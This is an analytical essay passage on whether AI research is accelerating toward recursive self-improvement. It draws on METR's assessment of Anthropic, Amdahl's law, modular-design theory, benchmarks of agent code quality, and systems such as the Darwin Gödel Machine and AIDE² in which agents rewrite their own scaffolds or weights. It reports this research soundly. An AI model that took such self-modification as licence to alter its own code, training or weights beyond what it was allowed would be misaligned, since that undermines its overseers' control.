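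Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. In September 2026 it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a model that misjudges work like its own would distort the index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation of these data by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. By his estimate, Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak support for that forecast. If Anthropic's work resembles OpenAI's, Claude took over the easier parts first, and the remaining three-quarters will be harder to automate.

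### Why a faster researcher doesn't make an equally fast laboratory

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation speeds up the whole by less. The rule that bears his name applies to any process made of several parts:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If a research project lasts ten weeks, and eight of them go into work that AI can do ten times faster, those eight weeks shrink to 0.8. The other two weeks don't change, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it can never go more than five times faster.

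In this example, doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2. Having it do nine weeks of the work instead of eight, at the original speed, raises the speed-up to 5.3. Once an AI is much faster than people at what it does, further gains come mainly from taking on new kinds of work. By the same rule, if the 26% of research that Claude leads had taken no time, and Claude had not helped with anything else, Anthropic's research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

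Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, but in practice people change the mix. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The formula leaves out the benefit of these extra experiments. But people presumably skipped the least promising experiments, so the extra ones are probably worth less on average than those they would have run anyway.

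Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the figure implies for research. Assuming that each line was as good as those people wrote before 2025, he found that every standard economic model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold per researcher from coding agents alone. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

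One common formula shows how a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research output. It multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to a power equal to its share of research. If coding accounts for half of research, eight times as much code with no change in other work raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding accounts for a third, the factor is 2. These results depend heavily on the assumption that all the new code is useful. If half of the new lines are padding, or belong to products unrelated to improving models, the useful increase is fourfold, and the factors fall to 2 and about 1.6.

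Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The gap between activity and releases would fit Amdahl's law if coding were a little over a third of the work of getting a release out. The download figures are more worrying, because they suggest that the additional releases weren't worth much to users. An AI company is in a better position than most software firms because it needs no outside customers for code that improves its own training runs, though it still has to find out whether the code does improve them.

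People in the field disagree about the numbers partly because personal gains differ from overall gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claimed fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. A real fourfold gain in labour would be as good as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings, which the author thought very unlikely. An employee who finishes a programming task in a quarter of the time can honestly report a fourfold gain even if the gain across all their work is much smaller.

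### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how much faster a whole laboratory has become requires looking at the models it produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal Anthropic data and conducted about fifteen interviews. The data included test scores of unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, amounts of code and employee surveys. METR's staff did not use the unreleased models themselves, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

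METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in pace.

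The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the individual models' scores. As Brinsa explains, the index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR therefore also relied on judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

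METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which would have been the simplest alternative explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

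If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That happens to be close to the value that OpenAI's staff put on their agents, although one figure concerns the progress of models at Anthropic and the other the worth of a worker at OpenAI. Both are far below what people say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. The figure was twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

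METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, since employees voted with emoji reactions and did not have to think hard about the answer. But the twelvefold and twofold figures may be consistent, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up of 55% of the work doubles the speed of the whole. If that is roughly what is happening at Anthropic, making the same 55% infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 times to 2.2 times, and any large further gain would have to come from the other 45%.

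So far, the AI has contributed mostly by helping human researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR's conclusion in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The assessment is limited evidence about φ because it covered a growing staff of people who used AI assistants and a growing supply of chips, while the condition for self-sustaining growth concerns AI systems that do the research on fixed hardware.

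The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

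In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the company's report was just under 2, with a higher true figure considered plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

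### Whether the gain feeds on itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, so it is not yet an intelligence explosion. To double the pace when λ is 0.7, a laboratory needs about 2.7 times the research effort, and more if improvements have become harder to find in the meantime. Doubling the pace again requires another such increase. METR had thought any clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power.

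Something other than the feedback loop could explain the acceleration. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The best fit was a separate, faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Their scores started higher and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. One invention could therefore have caused much of the general acceleration, without any help from AI systems doing research. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, well before the end of METR's baseline period.

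Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered two explanations for a jump in scores around the release of Claude Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was a much larger model and that Anthropic had brought future progress forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. He also considered a feedback loop in which AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, but doubted it. METR's later finding about training compute weakens the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company can put more of a steadily growing supply into one model. Alternatively, METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

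In September 2026 Ramez Naam, whose estimate of the difficulty of designing minds appeared earlier, asked in an essay where the intelligence explosion was. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures are hard to reconcile with a flat trend, but its overall progress partly supports his skepticism. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's figure for the industry since late 2024 is 14. The two rates are only roughly comparable because they cover different models and periods. Still, OpenAI's agents now work eleven times as many hours as they did earlier in the year, yet its models have improved only about 17% faster than the industry trend. Either the agents' work is slow to affect the scores, or much of it does not contribute to them.

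METR, by contrast, found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months, and no strongly diminishing returns. It inferred a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. Its index also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, which agents handle better than open-ended research. If anything, this makes the doubling an upper estimate for research ability as a whole, although METR also saw cases where the index had understated practical gains.

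The history of chip design is an older reason for caution about such loops. Chip makers have used computers to design computers for half a century. Their programs simulate circuits before anyone builds them, and place and wire billions of transistors, which no team could do by hand. Each generation of chips ran these programs faster and so helped with the design of the next. This loop produced steady exponential growth but no explosion.

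Low returns to research can't explain why doubling times did not get shorter, because r for chips has been about 5. With r at 5, progress speeds up if φ is above 0.2, so even a fairly weak link from better chips to more research effort would have been enough. This suggests that the link was weaker still. Design programs did their existing tasks faster every year, but engineers still decided what kind of chip to build and how to manufacture it, and better computers did not make them think faster. As with the twelvefold speed-up of 55% of the work, each further speed-up of the automated part achieved less.

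Unlike chip-design programs, AI agents can do a growing range of work, and that range is growing quickly if Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates are roughly right. But software research probably has lower returns than chip research did. If r is 1.2, φ has to be above 0.83 before progress speeds up, so AI would have to take over nearly all of the research, including the kinds of work at which agents now fail most often.

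## Modular design and local improvement

Bostrom models the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Adding AI researchers increases the effort, while modular design lowers recalcitrance by making it easier to add each improvement without breaking something else.

Engineers can change a module on its own as long as its interface stays the same. The interface is everything about the module that other parts rely on, such as the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. For an electrical socket, the interface is the voltage and the shape of the holes. A power company can replace a coal plant with a wind farm without affecting anyone's kettle, but doubling the voltage would burn out kettles across the country. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces or causes changes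 in others, so kettles are tightly coupled to the voltage but barely coupled to the fuel.

A program is modular when one part can be changed without changing many others, and dividing it into files does not guarantee this. Suppose twenty files all read customer addresses as a single line of text. If the company decides to store postcodes separately, a programmer has to edit all twenty. She would only have to edit one if that file handled storage and the other nineteen requested the postcode from it.

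### One program, two designs

The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in 1972, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, with a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. It takes lines of text, such as book titles, and produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "The Selfish Gene" also becomes "Selfish Gene The" and "Gene The Selfish". The program then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

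Parnas divided this program in two ways. The obvious way is by steps, with one part to read the lines and others to rotate, sort and print them. These parts all work on the same tables in memory, so each depends on the tables' exact layout. Parnas preferred to divide the program by design decisions, with each part hiding one decision from the others. For example, only the storage part depends on how the text is laid out in memory. Any other part that needs a character, such as the third character of the second word in line five, calls the storage part to get it.

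Both designs do the same job with about the same number of parts. Parnas then listed choices that the programmers might later want to change and checked which parts each change would affect.

| Change | Parts to edit if divided by steps | Parts to edit if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a new input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the text in memory | All | Storage |
| Pack the characters into memory differently | All | Storage |
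| Store each rotation in full, not as a pointer into the text | Rotation, sorting, printing | Rotation |
| Sort gradually as needed, not all at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

This containment works only for changes the designer foresaw. If users wanted to index pictures as well as text, a storage part that returns characters would be unsuitable, and most of the program would need rework under either design. Parnas also warned that dividing a program by design decisions can make it much slower, because so much time goes to calls between its parts.

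### Why containment speeds up improvement

If any part of a program can affect any other, a program with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts whose interactions may need checking, and one with a hundred parts has 4,950. If the hundred parts are divided into ten modules of ten that affect one another only through their interfaces, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules. That makes 495, a tenth as many. Separate teams can also work on separate modules at the same time. This would be especially useful to an AI that runs as thousands of copies, because the copies would spend less time undoing each other's changes.

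Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the best-known illustration of modular design in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora joins ten parts into a stable unit, then ten of these units into a larger one, then ten of the larger units into a watch. That takes 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) of ten steps each.

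Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call at every step. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. He needs about 23,000 attempts averaging roughly 100 steps each, so a watch takes him about 2.3 million steps. Hora finishes nine out of ten of his small assemblies at the first attempt and loses only about five steps when he fails, so a watch takes him about 1,170 steps. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long, but counting every step gives about 2,000. The figures differ because Simon compared the work each man loses per interruption and left out the steps Hora completes successfully.

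The advantage grows with size. A watch with 2,000 parts would take Hora about twice as long as before, but it would take Tempus about 23,000 times as long. Modularity therefore slows the growth of the work rather than just saving a fixed share of it, and a method has to do this to raise r, the returns to research effort. But both watchmakers are assembling a finished design, not improving it, and someone has already found the stable units for Hora.

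### Coupling and the rate of improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology that people improve by trial and error. Each component has its own cost, and a change to any component affects d components, including itself. In each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all the components it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of those components falls.

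Coupling slows this process because several random draws have to turn out well together. If new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each component currently costs 0.1, an independent component improves in 10% of attempts. If d is 2, two draws have to add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. If d is 4, four draws have to add up to less than 0.4, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The gap widens as the technology improves, because each time costs halve, the chance of success halves for an independent component but falls to a sixteenth when d is 4.

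In the long run, the total cost c falls as a power of the number of attempts t:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and equally likely draws correspond to γ = 1. With that value, the formula gives these results:

| Components that each change affects (d) | Remaining cost after ten times as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
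|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 32% | 4 times as many |
| 4 | 56% | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 79% | 1,024 times as many |

If we treat efficiency as the inverse of cost, and every attempt takes the same effort, then 1/(γd) equals r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort. In this model, halving the coupling doubles r, so modular design can provide more than a one-off gain. But d can't be less than 1, because changing a component always affects that component. With γ = 1, even perfect modularity only brings r up to 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. For r to exceed 1, γ must be below 1, which means single components must be fairly easy to improve.

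The number of components doesn't appear in the exponent. Adding components prolongs the slow start, but in the long run a large technology improves as fast as a small one with the same coupling. This result is the best theoretical support for the claim that the effort needed to make a change need not grow with the size of the system.

In real technologies, some components are more tightly coupled than others. A component can improve whenever an inventor changes anything that affects it, and it improves most easily through the change that affects the fewest components. In the long run, the whole technology improves only as fast as the component whose easiest change affects the most components. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design in which one component could improve only through changes to four components at once, while the others had easier routes. That component eventually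 made up most of the remaining cost, and the total cost then fell at the rate for d = 4, in rare, large steps. By the same logic, a program with dozens of loosely coupled modules and one tightly coupled core will eventually improve only as fast as the core.

In the model, inventors search blindly, and its creators accepted that an intelligent designer should do better. A capable AI would not choose changes at random, and it could also reduce coupling, whereas the model keeps the pattern of dependencies fixed. McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing engineers' dependency charts for different technologies with how quickly their costs had fallen, but did not do so. The formula therefore shows how coupling could lower r but gives no estimate of r for AI software.

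### Slow layers and frozen interfaces

Lanier pointed out that software and living things both build up layers that change at different speeds, such as an operating system and the applications that run on it. The slow layers protect the fast ones and let them change quickly, but he thought the slow layers usually determine what the whole system can become. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on Linux would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. Lanier thought that things that change fast can't change very much, so he doubted this would happen, just as he doubted that germs would soon evolve into owls.

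Neural networks since 2000 are a fairly good counterexample to Lanier's rule. Programs that run on Linux went from recognizing handwritten digits to writing software, while the operating system beneath them changed far less. The rule is too strong as a general law, although other slow layers, such as the chips, did have to change.

A weaker version of his point still holds, because a module can change freely only if its interface stays the same. The internet's original address format, which dates from 1981, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers foresaw that these would run out and published a replacement in the 1990s. Cables, phones and browsers have changed enormously since then, but much of the internet still uses the old format because so many devices and programs depend on it.

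Interfaces are hard to change mainly because many people would have to change their programs at once. An AI with access to all of a company's code could rewrite an interface and, at the same time, every part that uses it, so internal interfaces should constrain it less than they constrain human teams. It could not do this for interfaces the company shares with chip makers, customers or other companies.

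Some improvements also require breaking the boundaries between modules. Parnas's program packed four characters into each unit of memory. A sorting module that used this fact could compare four characters at a time, making that step up to four times faster, but the next change to the packing would break it. Engineers who want the fastest possible system must often accept more coupling between modules, which makes later improvements harder.

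### Whether software grows rigid with age

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, summarizes an argument by the economist Robin Hanson as a law: modifying any software system, including an advanced intelligence, makes it less flexible and more fragile, until engineers have to throw it away. If that were true, an AI might have to limit how much it learned in order to last.

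Lemire disagrees. He thinks that heavy updating makes software better, though he accepts that old programs stop working when nobody maintains them. His main example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Linus Torvalds first wrote it for one type of personal computer, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. When Lemire wrote, the kernel had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, far too much code for any one of them to remember.

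He credits this partly to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines of code. He also credits abstraction, which lets a programmer work at one level without thinking about the levels below. A music player, for example, doesn't need instructions for a particular sound chip. Test frameworks and version control, which keeps a record of every change, also help.

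Lemire concedes that a change is more likely to cause trouble in a complex program, and that a mistake at any level of abstraction can produce wrong results at the levels above. But he argues that if Hanson were right, we could measure a program's age by the damage from its updates, and heavily developed programs would decline faster than rarely changed ones, whereas he believes the opposite is true.

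Linux is a counterexample to the claim that updates must ruin a program. But it is one of the most successful programs ever written, and engineers may have kept updating it because it was unusually well designed. Programs that fared worse are easier to overlook because their owners replaced them. Linux also doesn't show that improvement stays easy, since thousands of people work on it. A program can become more useful every year while its recalcitrance rises, because each improvement takes more effort than the last.

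### Whether AI agents keep code modular

An AI that writes most of its own code will benefit from modularity only if it keeps that code modular. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42% and stayed high. Much of that increase came from the projects getting bigger. After adjusting for size, it was about 9%.

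He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later work. Their coefficient implies that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by about 39%. (Their text gives 64.5%, which does not follow from the coefficient.) A 42% increase in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%, which is far too little to cancel the early gain. He and colleagues thought it highly plausible that many developers had become frustrated with Cursor and used it less. So the study is good evidence that early agents made code more complex, but only weak evidence that complexity ended the speed-up.

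Later experiments had agents build on their own work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each of which grew over three to eight rounds. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. The agent then has to add support for two more programming languages, more advanced kinds of search, and finally three more languages. If it spreads Python-specific rules throughout the program in the first round, it has to rework them later, whereas a separate module for each language would make new ones easy to add. The instructions specify only what the program must do, so the agent has to choose its structure without being told what later rounds will require.

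Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved any problem completely. The best passed every test in only 14.8% of the rounds. They also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, and found that it rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and had nearly identical code for each of seven options. Average erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for 473 human-written projects. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but that comparison is unfair to the agents because each of their steps added a whole feature, while a human step could be a tiny edit.

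*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a similar problem in established programs. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when each task built on their own earlier work. The models kept adding features at a steady rate but increasingly broke existing ones, and the errors spread to later tasks that depended on them.

These scores do not show whether the agents' code was badly structured or wrong. To separate the two, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the contents of functions from existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept the rewritten versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on both the human and the agent version. In most comparisons agents did worse on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average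 gap was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The refactoring gap matters for modular design because programmers refactor to keep modules separate.

Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. Small changes in how the code checked input and handled errors predicted it better. Other code may have relied on the original behaviour in these cases, which would make that behaviour part of the interface even though no test covered it.

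Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, got a more favourable result with newer models. They took sequences of three changes from 50 real programs and ran each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code. If all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. But in two-thirds of cases the agent's code was failing earlier tests before the new task began. Where it passed them all, and the agent had not already solved the new task by accident, the success rate was 57.0% on its own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

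This suggests that agents mostly harm their later work by leaving things broken, and that their working code is about as easy for them to extend as human code. That would help self-improvement, because tests detect broken behaviour much more easily than bad structure. But the median program had only 1,744 lines, the median change was 17 lines, and no agent inherited more than two of its own changes. Bad structure does most of its damage in large programs after many changes, so the experiment could hardly have detected that damage.

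Newer models are better at keeping software working. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on updating real programs over up to 20 rounds. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 improved the most. Even so, most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, which is a change that breaks something that worked before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

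The evidence on structure is mixed. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered GPT-5.5's erosion to 0.21, well below the human average, so it can write cleaner code when asked. But the share of rounds in which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, so the cleaner code did not improve test results within eight rounds.

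## How modular AI systems themselves are

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the cost of maintaining machine learning systems. One of the main problems, they wrote, is that "changing anything changes everything." If engineers change one input to a trained model, the best weights for all its other inputs may change too. If this holds throughout an AI system, the system cannot improve itself one part at a time, however well it organizes its code.

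### How one changed input affects the rest

Suppose a letting agency trains a model to predict monthly rents from floor area and the number of bedrooms. Rents are £20 per square metre, but the agency's recorded floor areas leave out the bedrooms, which are 12 square metres each. From past rents, the model learns a weight of £20 for each recorded square metre and £240 for each bedroom. For a flat with 40 recorded square metres and two bedrooms, it correctly predicts £800 + £480 = £1,280.

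An engineer then corrects the floor-area figures to include the bedrooms. The same flat is now listed at 64 square metres, and the model predicts £1,280 + £480 = £1,760. The more accurate input makes the prediction worse because the model now counts the bedrooms twice. If the agency retrains the model, the weight for bedrooms falls from £240 to zero, even though nobody changed that input. Any other program that used the £240, perhaps to advise landlords on adding a bedroom, is then wrong too.

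The interface, in an engineer's sense, never changed, since floor area is still one number in square metres. But a trained model also depends on how the values of its inputs relate to one another, and nobody writes those relationships down.

One advantage of retraining over ordinary maintenance is that it adjusts all the weights without anyone having to find the ones affected by a change. A programmer who changes a conventional program has to find every part that relied on the old behaviour. Coupling inside a trained model therefore requires computing time more than human attention. Retraining takes negligible time for a model with two weights, but it can take weeks on thousands of chips for a large language model.

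Sculley and colleagues considered splitting a system into separately trained models and combining their answers, but warned that this creates a new form of coupling. Suppose three models vote on 100 questions. Each gets 20 wrong, but no two fail on the same question, so the majority is always right. Engineers then improve the first model until it gets only 10 wrong, but the second model also gets those 10 wrong. The majority now fails on those 10 questions, so the system is worse even though the first model makes half as many errors.

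### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

The scaffold is the most modular layer of an AI system. It is ordinary code that exchanges text with the model, so an AI can rewrite it without retraining anything.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code. The archive also kept weaker agents, since one of them might lead to a much better version.

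The agents' success rates rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and better ways of handling long inputs. Their language model stayed the same, and they could not change the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

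Zhang and colleagues assumed that better coding agents would also be better at rewriting themselves, because that is a coding task. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* About 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain therefore came without any improvement in the agent making the changes, and the other 11 probably came from later agents being better at making them. But the original agent was deliberately basic, which left plenty of room for early gains, so the result doesn't show that the loop would keep getting stronger.

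In a later system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The inner agent then tackles a set of tasks on a fixed budget, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the solutions score better on data hidden from the inner agent. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that engineers at the start-up Weco AI had developed over two years.

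These gains carried over to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. But improvements became less frequent. The first two successful rewrites came within six proposals, and the other five took another 79.

The final agent had also accumulated clutter. One of its new rules was supposed to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, they found that it had never changed a choice. They also found the agent hard to interpret and could not tell which parts produced the gains. After seven accepted changes, it already showed some of the maintenance difficulty that Lanier had described.

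The outer agent, which did the improving, was not itself improved during this run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested one of the rewritten agents in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-engineered agent for three more. The rewritten agent's average final score was 0.780, and the human-engineered agent's was 0.782. The rewritten agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-engineered agent, but the results varied too much across so few runs to show whether it was a better improver.

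Another system, ELITE, tests modularity more directly because it tries to merge separate improvements. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose seven changes to itself and build each in a separate copy. The agent then read the code of every copy that ran, decided which changes were compatible and combined those in one new version. Simple checks confirmed that this version worked as a program, but the system never used scores on real tasks to decide what to keep. Without the checks, the final agents did no better than the original.

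The table below compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine when both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected its agents by their scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. Neither system used the other two benchmarks during its search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
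| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE kept part of its gain on the unfamiliar benchmarks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine lost all of its gain. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their agents' new features helped across models and benchmarks. However, Ren and colleagues were comparing their own system with a rival, and the contrast was weaker with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot. Still, selecting agents on one small set of tasks can produce improvements that are of little use elsewhere.

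Scaffolds that ELITE had developed with one model also did well with the other, as expected if scaffold and model are separate modules. But the model still largely determined how well an agent could perform. The two systems scored 46% and 50% on SWE-bench Pro with Qwen, and 86% and 87% with DeepSeek. Ren and colleagues measured how well the agents solved programming tasks, but did not test whether later agents were better at improving themselves.

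### Training code and data

Some training code is nearly as easy to separate as the scaffold. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, made one matrix-multiplication routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports. The new routine does the same calculation as the old one, so engineers could swap it in without reconsidering anything else. Total training time fell by only about 1%, which implies the routine had taken about 5% of it.

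Other training code determines what the model learns, including the code that sets the architecture or the size of each adjustment to the weights. The file containing this code is a module in the programmer's sense, but changing one of these settings affects every weight in the next model, even if the change takes only one line.

The effects of training data aren't modular either. Each batch of text adjusts weights throughout the network, and the weights that help with French grammar also help with arithmetic and programming. Engineers can add a folder of chemistry papers without changing the rest of the data, but they can't confine its effects to chemistry. Training a finished model on new material can also damage its older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

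This is an obstacle for systems that train on data they write themselves. In SEAL, a method from MIT, a model writes its own training exercises from new information and chooses settings such as the number of training rounds. The model's accuracy on questions about new material rose from 32.7% to 47.0%, but repeated updates risked damaging its existing knowledge. Its creators recommended moving facts out of the weights and into an external store, a more modular layer where the system can correct one fact without disturbing the others.

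Coupling can also extend from one round of training to the next. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems at the limit of what another copy can solve, and the two take turns training. A small model gained 6.5 points in mathematics this way. But after a few rounds, the answers the system used as training labels became less reliable and performance fell, because later rounds were training on mistakes from earlier ones.

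### Editing the weights directly

Weights are the hardest layer to improve piece by piece. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its graded answers to maths problems, and a way to run edited copies of itself. They blocked ordinary training methods, so the model had to reason out each change and write code to make it. The preprint appeared on 16 November. Ten days later, The Rio Times, an automated newsroom, found no independent replication (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

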